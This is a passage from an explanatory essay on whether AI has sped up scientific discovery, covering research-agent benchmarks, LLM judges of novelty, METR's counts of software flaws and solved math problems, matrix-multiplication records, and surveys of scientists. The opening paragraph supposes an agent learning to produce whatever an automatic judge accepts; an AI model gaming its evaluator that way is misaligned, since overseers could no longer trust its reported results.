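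Automatic scoring makes the test easy to repeat, and Yang and colleagues hope developers will use it to improve their agents. Goodhart's law is a danger, because an agent could learn to produce whatever the judge accepts as a control. The judge was a single model, also with reasoning switched off, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human experts. Each agent attempted each task only once.

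### Repeating published work

Agents do better when someone else has decided what to test. In a replication benchmark, the agent gets a published study and has to reproduce its results, sometimes without the original code. Kirgis and colleagues report that the best models are now far better at this than they were two years ago.

ReplicationBench, one of the harder benchmarks, asks agents to repeat the main results of astrophysics papers. When it was released in late 2025, the best models scored under 20%. That figure is a year old, and current models may score higher.

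Replication can expose mistakes in published work, which makes it valuable. But like every retrospective test, it is limited as evidence about discovery, because the original researchers had already chosen the question, the data and the method. The agents in the shadow evaluation did badly when they had to choose data and experiments themselves.

### Why novelty is hard to score

The high novelty scores in TruthInsightBench are suspect because language models seem to be poor judges of novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested this with research questions, which are easier to compare than whole studies. It used language models to extract 1,434 questions from 746 well-cited computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work behind each paper and proposed five questions of their own.

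Language models acting as judges rated the machine-written questions as highly novel and preferred them to the questions the papers' authors had pursued. This preference was stronger when the models saw both kinds side by side. Human experts preferred the authors' questions. They found many of the machine-written ones narrow, for example because those questions stayed close to a single earlier paper or dataset.

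Sinhahajari and colleagues' counting method accounts for part of the judges' preference. The machine won if any one of its five questions beat the authors' single question. If all six were equally good and a judge ranked them at random, the machine would win five times out of six. The counting method can't explain why human experts comparing the same questions disagreed with the judges. A preference for machine-written prose can't easily explain the disagreement either, since a language model had also worded the authors' questions. The judges came closer to the experts' view when the researchers asked them specifically about narrowness, so better instructions may reduce the disagreement.

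The AI Scientist measures how much an idea resembles earlier papers, which avoids asking for an opinion on its originality. But an old idea in new vocabulary can look original by this measure, as can a trivial change to a known method. Such a search would also probably miss an answer like the one to Erdős problem 1089, which was in a passing remark in a paper about something else.

Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of novelty. The experts may have preferred the questions taken from heavily cited papers because those questions were better, whether or not they were newer. Conference reviewers face the same difficulty, since a careful, well-written paper can seem more original than a clumsy one with the same idea. An automatic judge trained on such ratings would learn to recognise good papers but could still miss that someone had already published the result.

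## Has the rate of discovery risen?

It is hard to tell whether a single paper contains anything new, but a large speed-up across a field should be visible even if people misjudge some of the papers. On 14 August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which looks for a speed-up in public records instead of test scores. They found a sharp rise in reported software flaws, a likely but smaller rise in mathematics and no clear change in algorithms. New results that autumn made the finding on mathematics look too cautious and overturned part of the finding on algorithms.

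### How the method works

Cunningham and Rush count any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a way to make an existing program faster. They plotted records covering several years and looked for changes in slope that would show discoveries had started to arrive faster. They marked January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might start to be visible.

This approach has a big advantage over collecting company announcements. It includes discoveries people made with AI's help, even if nobody mentioned the AI, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much credit the AI deserves. But a steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. If people started spending more money on a problem in January 2026, the graph could look the same.

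AI agents collected and analysed all the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results but warn that mistakes probably remain, and describe their conclusions as "very loose observations".

### Software flaws

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. Confirmed vulnerabilities usually get a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which makes them easy to count. Two of the projects in the data are cURL, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic.

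| | 2025 | 2026, to date of count | 2026 yearly pace | Pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 75 | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 66 | 11 times | 18, possibly 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 580 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 3,150 | 2.5 times | 26 |

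The yearly pace assumes that the rest of 2026 continues like the first part, which is risky for cURL because it publishes flaws in batches. The cURL count ended in the same week as a record release that fixed 18 flaws, and stopping just before that release would have given a pace of about 38 a year. But later releases support the higher figure. AISLE (2026), a company that searches for flaws with AI, reports that cURL fixed 24 more on 14 October, after fixing six of AISLE's finds in the previous release. That brings the total to at least 66 by mid-October, or about 84 a year.

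The flaws credited to AI don't account for the whole rise. Without those 15, cURL would still have been on pace for about 44 flaws a year, nearly five times the 2025 total. Some people may have used AI without mentioning it, and others may have searched harder because cURL was in the news.

The reports also became more accurate. Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, wrote in May that they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate (quoted in Willison (2026), *The pressure*). Confirmed flaws rose about eightfold, so a much larger share of the reports must have been right. Earlier AI-written reports had described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened, and on 1 February cURL had stopped paying rewards for reports.

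Most of the new flaws are minor, but the share of cURL flaws rated "low" fell from seven of nine in 2025 to 22 of 36. Of the 15 flaws credited to AI, 12 were low, compared with 10 of the other 21. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the record June release contained 14 low and four medium flaws and nothing worse. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an Anthropic scanner sent cURL 45 more claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November and rated 44 of them low and one medium. Across the records that include severity, the number of more serious flaws also rose, though generally more slowly.

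Attackers' use of flaws grew much less than the number of new CVEs. According to the security company VulnCheck, new CVEs rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while exploited flaws rose by 10%. The American cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited flaws was also growing slowly.

Attackers may take months or years to exploit a published flaw, so exploitation could still catch up. If developers fix flaws before attackers can use them, slow growth in exploitation is partly a sign of success. But many of the flaws found in cURL are minor, so finding eight times as many does not make it eight times safer.

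### Mathematical papers and old lists

Mathematicians are writing more papers. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in July 2026, about twice as many as in January (377) or in an average month of 2025 (368). Cunningham and Rush don't use the number of papers to measure discoveries, because anyone with a language model can now write papers faster.

Another way to measure the rate of discovery is to count solutions to open problems that mathematicians listed beforehand, which prevents a company from choosing easy questions after the fact. David Hilbert's list from 1900 and the Millennium Prize Problems have too few solutions to show a trend. The Open Problems Project, which covers computational geometry, has 78 problems. Researchers had solved 13 of them by 2010 and have solved only four since, none of which is credited to AI.

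By August AI had helped to solve three problems from the lists. The most famous was the Jacobian conjecture, one of the 18 problems that Stephen Smale listed in 1998. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn several numbers into the same number of new ones using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another polynomial map reverses it by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v).

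Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three variables to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it. The determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. In the counterexample, it equals 1 everywhere. The counterexample also works in higher dimensions, because the map can leave extra variables unchanged, but it doesn't settle the case of two variables.

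A counterexample of this kind is much easier to check than to find. Over the complex numbers, a map that disproves the conjecture must send two different points to the same point. A checker only has to calculate the determinant and put both points into the formula.

The other two problems come from a list of 100 that the mathematician Ben Green has maintained since 2018. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro solved Problem 44. OpenAI's Astra solved half of Problem 100 by constructing a group (roughly, a set of symmetries) that is not "sofic", meaning that permutations of finite sets can't approximate it. OpenAI published ten results on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and called them "a selection", so readers can't work out Astra's success rate from them.

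Three mathematicians also solved Green's Problem 90. If the half-solution counts as one, his list has had three solutions in seven and a half months, compared with 13 in the previous seven years. At the old rate, the chance of three or more solutions in a period that short would be about 11%, so Cunningham and Rush were right to call this weak evidence.

Thomas Bloom's Erdős list has many more solutions, but their dates are unreliable. Bloom warns that his site is "not intended as a record of when the solutions actually happened". Cunningham and Rush dated each solution by the publication year of the paper Bloom cites for it. Their graph rises in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI is credited in many solutions.

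Cunningham and Rush have no good explanation for the 2024 rise. The website may be one cause. Bloom began collecting the problems only in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine, and a public list probably led more people to work on them.

### Algorithms

Cunningham and Rush used seven records of algorithms, and none showed a clear change like the one in software flaws. Two of them had AI-assisted improvements. The better known, nanoGPT, is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. By one estimate, the computing needed to reach that standard fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. AI received credit for five improvements, which together made up a fairly small share of this progress. Improvements had become regular in September 2025, before the January breakpoint, and people may have used AI for some of them without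 saying so.

Gurobi is commercial software for problems such as scheduling flights or planning deliveries. Its annual releases from 2022 to 2025 made it faster by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. This looks like a slowdown, but the record has no release from 2026, so it doesn't cover the period after the breakpoint.

The chess program Stockfish provides better evidence. Testers run 20,000 games between each new version and the same old version on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, for a total of about 675, and the rate has not risen recently. A program 50 points stronger than its opponent should score about 57%. A language model has been credited with one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster in July 2026, but with none of the Elo gains.

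The last record is the matrix-multiplication exponent, ω, which describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Doubling the width and height of the tables multiplies the work by 2^ω. With the school method the exponent is 3, so the work grows eightfold. Mathematicians lowered the proven upper limit on ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.371339. Cunningham and Rush wrote that every step was a human proof and there was no sign of acceleration.

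### The record that fell in October

The statement about human proofs was out of date within three days. On 17 August, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the limit to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, 2026). They first used a standard machine-learning technique to solve a larger version of an optimisation problem from earlier proofs. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving computer code, then refined their program and accounted for about 40% of the gain. The improvement was again tiny and used the "laser method", as had every improvement of the previous 40 years. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the limit to 2.371159.

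OpenAI's October release lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.25. The drop was about 50 times as large as all the improvements from 2010 to 2024 combined. *Matrix Multiplication*, a page that tracks the problem, reports that even broad generalisations of the laser method cannot get below about 2.3078. The record had barely changed because mathematicians were refining the laser method, which was close to its limit, whereas OpenAI's model used different ideas.

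Its proof relies on a way to multiply a polynomial with a terms by one with b terms using a + b − 1 multiplications, instead of the a × b needed to multiply term by term. The method evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point and finds the polynomial that fits the results. For two polynomials of ten terms each, this takes 19 multiplications instead of 100. The proof packs many small matrix multiplications into these polynomial multiplications, then combines them into one large matrix multiplication.

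On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam published *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), which gives their own version of the proof and extends it to every number system that allows division. They also showed that the proof's ingredients cannot give a limit below 2.25. A second paper, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), proves the same limit with elementary methods. The result is therefore much better supported than most of the October manuscripts, and people can already explain why it works.

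In late November OpenAI claimed to have proved that ω is exactly 2.25. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the Lean version covers a narrower statement than the paper because it leaves out methods that use division. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* says the claim has not been peer reviewed. If the proof is correct, the record cannot improve any further, so a lack of new records will not mean that progress has stalled.

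The October result changes the finding for the ω record, which measures progress in mathematics. It is not evidence of faster progress in software that people run, which nanoGPT, Gurobi and Stockfish measure.

### Mathematics after August

The case for acceleration in mathematics is now much stronger. In one autumn, Lean accepted AI-assisted proofs for two of the seven Millennium problems: Navier–Stokes with an outside force in September, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. People had solved only one of the seven in the previous 26 years. Clay has not formally recognised either new proof. The Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's, Smale's and Clay's lists of problems, so adding up the solved problems from all three lists would count its proof three times.

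Discoveries in the October release are harder to count. Mowshowitz cites a ranking called Proof of Atlas, according to which the release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. That would be a far faster rate than on any of the older lists. But the ranking's value depends on its choice of problems, and specialists have not checked all the solutions. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI corrected 14 of the manuscripts, in addition to the three it withdrew.

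The results also vary in importance. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. Solving such questions may still be valuable, but it can't be compared with solving problems from an existing list.

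The release also shows how publication dates can distort a graph of discoveries. In September OpenAI said that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it didn't say which, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A graph by publication date would put all of them on 6 October.

Cunningham and Rush planned to keep updating their data, but METR's *Notes* page, whose latest entry is from 16 November, lists no later version or reply.

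### Money, difficulty, secrecy and data quality

Cunningham and Rush suggest four reasons why some records rose and others didn't, but they don't test them.

Spending and attention affected how many software flaws were found. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing them. AISLE (2026) says in another post that Stenberg's article about a single flaw found by Anthropic's Mythos prompted the surge in searching that led to June's record release.

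But effort alone didn't guarantee results. A security engineer working with OpenAI spent a week on cURL's code and reported 22 issues. Stenberg had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when he wrote his newsletter *Daniel's week* (12 June 2026). On 24 August he wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's security tool could find nothing more. AISLE then submitted 29 reports, of which 28 were valid and six became CVEs within days, according to Fort (2026), *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, and the company's later press release. AISLE is advertising its product, but Stenberg has publicly praised the accuracy of its work. The results seem to have depended on the specialised software and the people using it, as well as the amount of searching. AI attempts at the nanoGPT record have also achieved little so far, despite heavy spending.

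**Difficulty.** Stockfish and Gurobi may have few easy improvements left after years of expert work. But cURL had also been through years of audits, and one of the flaws people found in it in June was 25 years old. The fall in ω is another reason not to assume that a flat record means the remaining problems are too hard for AI.

AI companies have good reason to hide better ways of training models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR investigation published on 5 November found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change is clear only when unreleased models are included.

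Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for that figure. Hidden improvements could therefore explain why the public nanoGPT record has not accelerated. But the 1.9 figure comes from benchmark scores, so it can't independently confirm that higher scores lead to more discoveries. Secrecy is also a poor explanation for Stockfish, because few people would gain from hiding a better chess program.

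Poor data could hide an acceleration, and Gurobi's lack of a 2026 release is an obvious gap. But bad data can't explain the whole pattern, because Stockfish has some of the best data in the collection and shows no acceleration, while the poorly dated Erdős solutions show one.

### Is cheap checking a better explanation?

Wei's rule, that AI improves fastest on tasks with easily checked answers, seems to fit only some of these cases. It fits the flaws and the mathematics, because a program can show that a flaw makes cURL crash and Lean can check a proof. But nanoGPT and Stockfish records have not risen quickly, even though a timer can check a nanoGPT record and automated games can test Stockfish, so easy checking does not seem to be enough.

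Software flaws also take more work to check than it seems. Stenberg says that AI is great at finding bugs but weak at judging whether they are a security risk. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he estimates that each report takes people hours to days. cURL stopped accepting reports for part of July because its team was overwhelmed. By late October, about ten reports were arriving each day, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026), and the team decided to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public.

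Cunningham and Rush's data can't properly test Wei's rule, because they mostly chose fields where progress can be counted, and results in those fields tend to be easy to check. A fair test would also need fields where checking results is slow and expensive, such as drug development.

The way each record counts success probably explains more of the difference. Every new flaw adds one to cURL's total, no matter how many came before, and every solved problem shortens a mathematical list. A nanoGPT entry counts only if it beats the previous best, so a hundred good ideas that fall slightly short leave the record unchanged. AI systems that can make many modest discoveries will therefore raise counts of flaws found or problems solved long before they improve a best result. ω is also a best result, and it barely changed until a model found a new method.

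## Papers, scientists' time and the wait for experiments

METR looked for a speed-up in discoveries since January 2026. Many of the researchers who have studied much longer periods think science was already becoming less productive decades before chatbots. If they are right, AI has to make up for that decline before science as a whole gets any faster. Scientists who use AI report saving a lot of time, but mostly on computer work. Their experiments still take about as long as before.

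### Was science already slowing down?

The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that progress over the same period was constant at best. Progress has no agreed unit, so every study of it has to choose a substitute measure.

The best-known economic estimate of research productivity is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They divided the rate at which a technology improves by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated from research spending and wages. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they calculated that research productivity had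 fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

The main objection to this method is that it measures progress in percentages. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a million times as many. If we counted added transistors instead, we would conclude that chip researchers had become far more productive. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity in whole economies tends to grow by steady amounts, so we shouldn't have expected a steady percentage. His argument changes what counts as a slowdown, but sustaining the same percentage growth has still taken more and more people. If research productivity halves every 13 years, a tool that doubled it once would offset only 13 years of decline.

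Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations instead in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), which covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that when a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors will cite the paper without citing its references. Suppose that six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references. The two that cite both count against it, so its score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the physical sciences, the average score fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010.

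The most serious objection concerns missing data. A paper with no references listed in the database automatically scores 1, because later papers can't be recorded as citing both it and its references. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that older papers are more likely to have this problem, which could explain the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after they allow for this. Citation habits have also changed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the measure does not even class the AlphaFold paper as disruptive.

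The average can also fall while progress holds steady. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously, so their share fell. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress has clearly slowed relative to the people and money involved, but that it is less clear whether it has slowed overall. The evidence supports the claim of a relative slowdown fairly well.

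### AI users among 41 million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by Nature, is the largest study of AI's effect on science. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75%. Experts who checked a sample mostly agreed with its choices.

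Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for the others.

The papers themselves covered a narrower range of topics. To measure this, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects got similar lists. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with 768 dimensions. For each field, the team took 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, found the centre of each group and measured how far the most distant paper was from it. They call this distance the knowledge extent:

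KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of one paper and c is the average position of the group. They repeated this 1,000 times per field and found that the typical knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that people were working on the same popular problems without building on one another's results.

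Hao and colleagues found that 1,000 AI papers were less spread out on the map than 1,000 others. That comparison can't establish their claim that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". More than 99% of the papers didn't use AI, so science as a whole could have kept its full range. Some of the difference may also come from wording, since papers that use the same technique describe it in similar terms, which places them closer together.

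The career advantages are correlations too. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may be more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers and still found an advantage, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish its cause. Such a comparison misses differences that don't show up in a publication record, such as access to a large dataset.

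Most of the study also covers tools older than chatbots. The common methods include support vector machines, which learn to sort data into categories, and the image-recognition networks of the 2010s. These need a lot of data, and Hao and colleagues found that data availability was the main reason AI papers clustered where they did. A chatbot can help with a subject that has hardly any data, so it might not narrow science in the same way. The team's early results for the years since 2023 look similar to the older ones, but a chemist who uses ChatGPT to write code without mentioning it in the abstract would count as a non-user.

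### Time saved and time spent checking

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 cover current tools. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, drew on a survey of scientists and 15 million exchanges with Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They estimated that it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

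Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking what the AI had produced, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking gains just over five hours.

OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a plan giving them free access to its models. An automatic classifier sorted more than 580,000 of their messages by purpose, without the researchers reading them. Reading accounted for 28% of the average scientist's messages and writing for 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). About two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. They asked it to propose a research question in 23%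 of the messages about ideas, but more often asked for help with an idea or problem of their own.

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of these scientists, who estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. They thought coding would have taken almost three times as long without it. About 45% said that having to check or correct the answers limited how useful AI was.

The estimates of a 1.9-times speed-up and seven hours saved a week may be compatible if the speed-up applies only to work done with AI. At 1.9 times the normal speed, each hour of work with AI saves 0.9 hours, so saving seven hours would require about eight hours of AI-assisted work a week. In a 40-hour week, the scientist would do what used to take 47 hours, an overall speed-up of less than 1.2 times.

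OpenAI's most widely reported figure, that 98% of scientists expect AI to speed up discovery, is a forecast and doesn't show that any discovery has come sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the survey asked people to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all expected it sooner with AI, and about half expected it three to six years sooner, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

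Google and OpenAI both sell AI to scientists, and the time savings in their studies are the scientists' own estimates. Google recruited its respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and OpenAI's respondents had applied for ChatGPT access. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville said people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

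Experimental evidence supports Glynn's view. In 2025 METR timed 16 experienced software developers on 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer on the tasks with AI. The tools were from early 2025, and current ones may well save time. But the experiment shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time, so estimates like seven hours or 1.9 times need to be checked against measured times.

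### The study MIT disowned

One study seemed to have solved this problem. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described an unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The random order would have ruled out the explanation that better scientists choose to use AI, and other people could count the materials and patents. Prominent economists praised the work, and newspapers reported it widely.

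In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public view. It did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy. The paper's numbers still appear in other writing. *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science*, in the Rockefeller University newsletter Natural Selections, reports the 1,018 scientists and the 39% rise in patents as an ordinary finding, perhaps because it appeared before MIT's announcement.

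The paper had a better design than any of the surveys, but outsiders couldn't see the data or ask the company whether the experiment had taken place. Outsiders can't read the messages behind the Google and OpenAI studies either. Nobody has given a reason to doubt those data are real, but a striking result from private data deserves caution until someone else can examine the data.

### The wait for experiments

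Suppose a project takes ten months of analysis and ten months of experiments. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, it takes one month, but the experiments still take ten. The project then takes 11 months instead of 20, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the analysis took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the speed-up for the whole project is 1/((1 − p) + p/s). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The result depends heavily on how much of the work AI can speed up:

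| Share of the project that is analysis | Speed-up if analysis is 10 times faster | Speed-up if analysis is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

This helps explain why mathematics has moved so much faster than biology, since almost all the work in a mathematical project is thinking, writing or checking. It is also relevant to the forecasts in OpenAI's survey. If a ten-year discovery arrives six years sooner, it takes four years, which is 2.5 times as fast. That is impossible if five of the original ten years are laboratory work that still goes at the old pace.

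Similarly, in a study of software by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but increased releases far less (cited in Brand, 2026, *Where is the acceleration of science?*). People still had to decide what to build, test it and put it together.

In Google's survey, 44% of the 637 scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. In answer to another question, 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These figures are also self-reported, but a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate them.

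A longer list of hypotheses is useful only if it helps scientists choose better experiments. A laboratory that can test 20 hypotheses a year, of which one in ten turns out to be right, would make two findings a year. If AI lengthened its list from 30 hypotheses to 300, the laboratory could still test only 20 and would make the same two findings. But if AI ranked the list well enough that one in five of the tested hypotheses was right, the laboratory would make four findings with the same equipment.

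The calculation with the 20-month project assumes that AI leaves the experiments as they were, and this is its main weakness. Better predictions can make some experiments unnecessary, as AlphaFold has for biologists who only need a rough protein shape. But a wrong ranking would waste laboratory time, and scientists can only find out how good a ranking is by running experiments.

Robots could speed up the experiments themselves. The A-Lab, for example, tried hundreds of recipes with little human help. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

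AI might also help people do hands-on laboratory work better. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices carry out work in a physical laboratory, some with language models and the internet and others with the internet alone. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Those percentages come to about four people in one group and five in the other. A difference of one person isn't evidence that AI made anyone worse, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025, and an experienced scientist might get more out of them than a beginner. The result suggests that good advice from AI wasn't enough to make up for a lack of practical skill. Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models.

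### Could AI slow science down?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could make science slower. They compare the current use of AI to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is holding up the traffic. They argue that scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number of papers grows, they rely more on work that is already famous. Unfamiliar ideas are then less likely to be noticed, and ambitious researchers learn to stay close to what others are doing. If AI makes papers easier to write, these problems get worse.

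By mid-2026 there was little sign of a surge in papers in most fields. Brand found that output in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other large categories had sped up only slightly. Papers didn't contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Authors who had been posting since before 2020 put their names on more papers, but mostly because teams had grown. These findings are disappointing for anyone who expected AI to have accelerated science by then, but they also show that the overload Narayanan and Kapoor fear had hardly begun. That may have changed since Brand published in June, as METR's count of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July.

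Their argument also concerns errors. Many scientists have little training in software, and peer reviewers rarely look at code. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before chatbots. People who build on these papers waste time. AI can find errors as well as cause them, and Narayanan and Kapoor would like developers to build more tools to find them.

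Scientists don't seem to use that ability much yet. Brand had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs from arXiv papers, and the share in which it found errors was, if anything, slightly higher in 2025 than in earlier years. Some of those errors may be GPT-5.4's own mistakes. But if mathematicians routinely checked their proofs with AI before posting them, the errors that AI can detect should have become rarer.

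The deepest disagreement is about whether science can progress without people understanding the results. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth. Whenever a planet wasn't where they predicted, they added another small circle to its path, and their predictions became very accurate. Better predictions would never have led them to the idea that the planets go round the Sun. AI could likewise make a wrong theory predict so well that nobody looks for a better one. In a study Narayanan and Kapoor cite, a model trained on ten million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

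Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, is much more hopeful and has made the case for a golden age of science. In his 2023 essay *The Third Magic*, he argued that some things may be too complicated for any simple law to describe. Human language is one example. Language models can hold a conversation, though nobody ever wrote down a set of rules that could. A theory of such things might never come, but a machine that predicts them well lets people act without one. On this view, AI would open up subjects where the usual methods of science have made little progress.

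AlphaFold is good evidence for Smith, because biologists use its predictions of protein shapes every day and could not calculate those shapes from a simple theory. But the planetary model is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a model that has only learned the pattern of past orbits may fail for a moon or a spacecraft unlike anything in its training data, where a law of gravity would still work. Who is right probably depends on the field, particularly on how often people need predictions about situations that nobody has measured.

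Pure mathematics is the hardest case for Smith, because a true statement has little use there unless someone understands why it is true. Narayanan and Kapoor retell the mathematician William Thurston's story of how he proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, early in his career. Other people left the subject because they thought he was finishing it, although many good questions remained. Newcomers also found his proofs hard to follow. AI could have the same effect on many subjects at once. The Fields medallists made a similar complaint after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

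A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's July 2025 essay was about the language models of that time, while the AI leaders they criticised were predicting what much more capable systems would do. That is a fair objection to their points about careless errors, which better models may solve. Their point about attention still holds unless scientists also let AI decide which results are worth their time, because more capable systems will produce even more to read. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had already used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

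## How to judge a claim that AI made a discovery

Scientists can't read everything AI systems now help to produce, so they have to decide which claims deserve their time. The easiest way to compare the cases so far is to ask the same five questions about each.

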